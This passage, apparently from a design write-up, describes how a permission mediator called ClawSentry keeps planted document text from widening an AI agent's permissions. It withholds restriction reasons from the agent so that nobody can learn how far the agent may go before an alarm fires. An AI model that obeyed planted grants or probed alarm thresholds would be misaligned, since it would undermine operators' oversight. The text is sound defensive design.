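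The user also needs a way to restore the permission, and the agent must not be able to use it. ClawSentry accepts wider permissions for a session only through channels that the operator controls, so text planted in a document can't grant them. Detailed reasons for a restriction could help an attacker learn how far the agent can go before it triggers an alarm. The mediator could give these reasons to the user and tell the agent only that the call needs approval.
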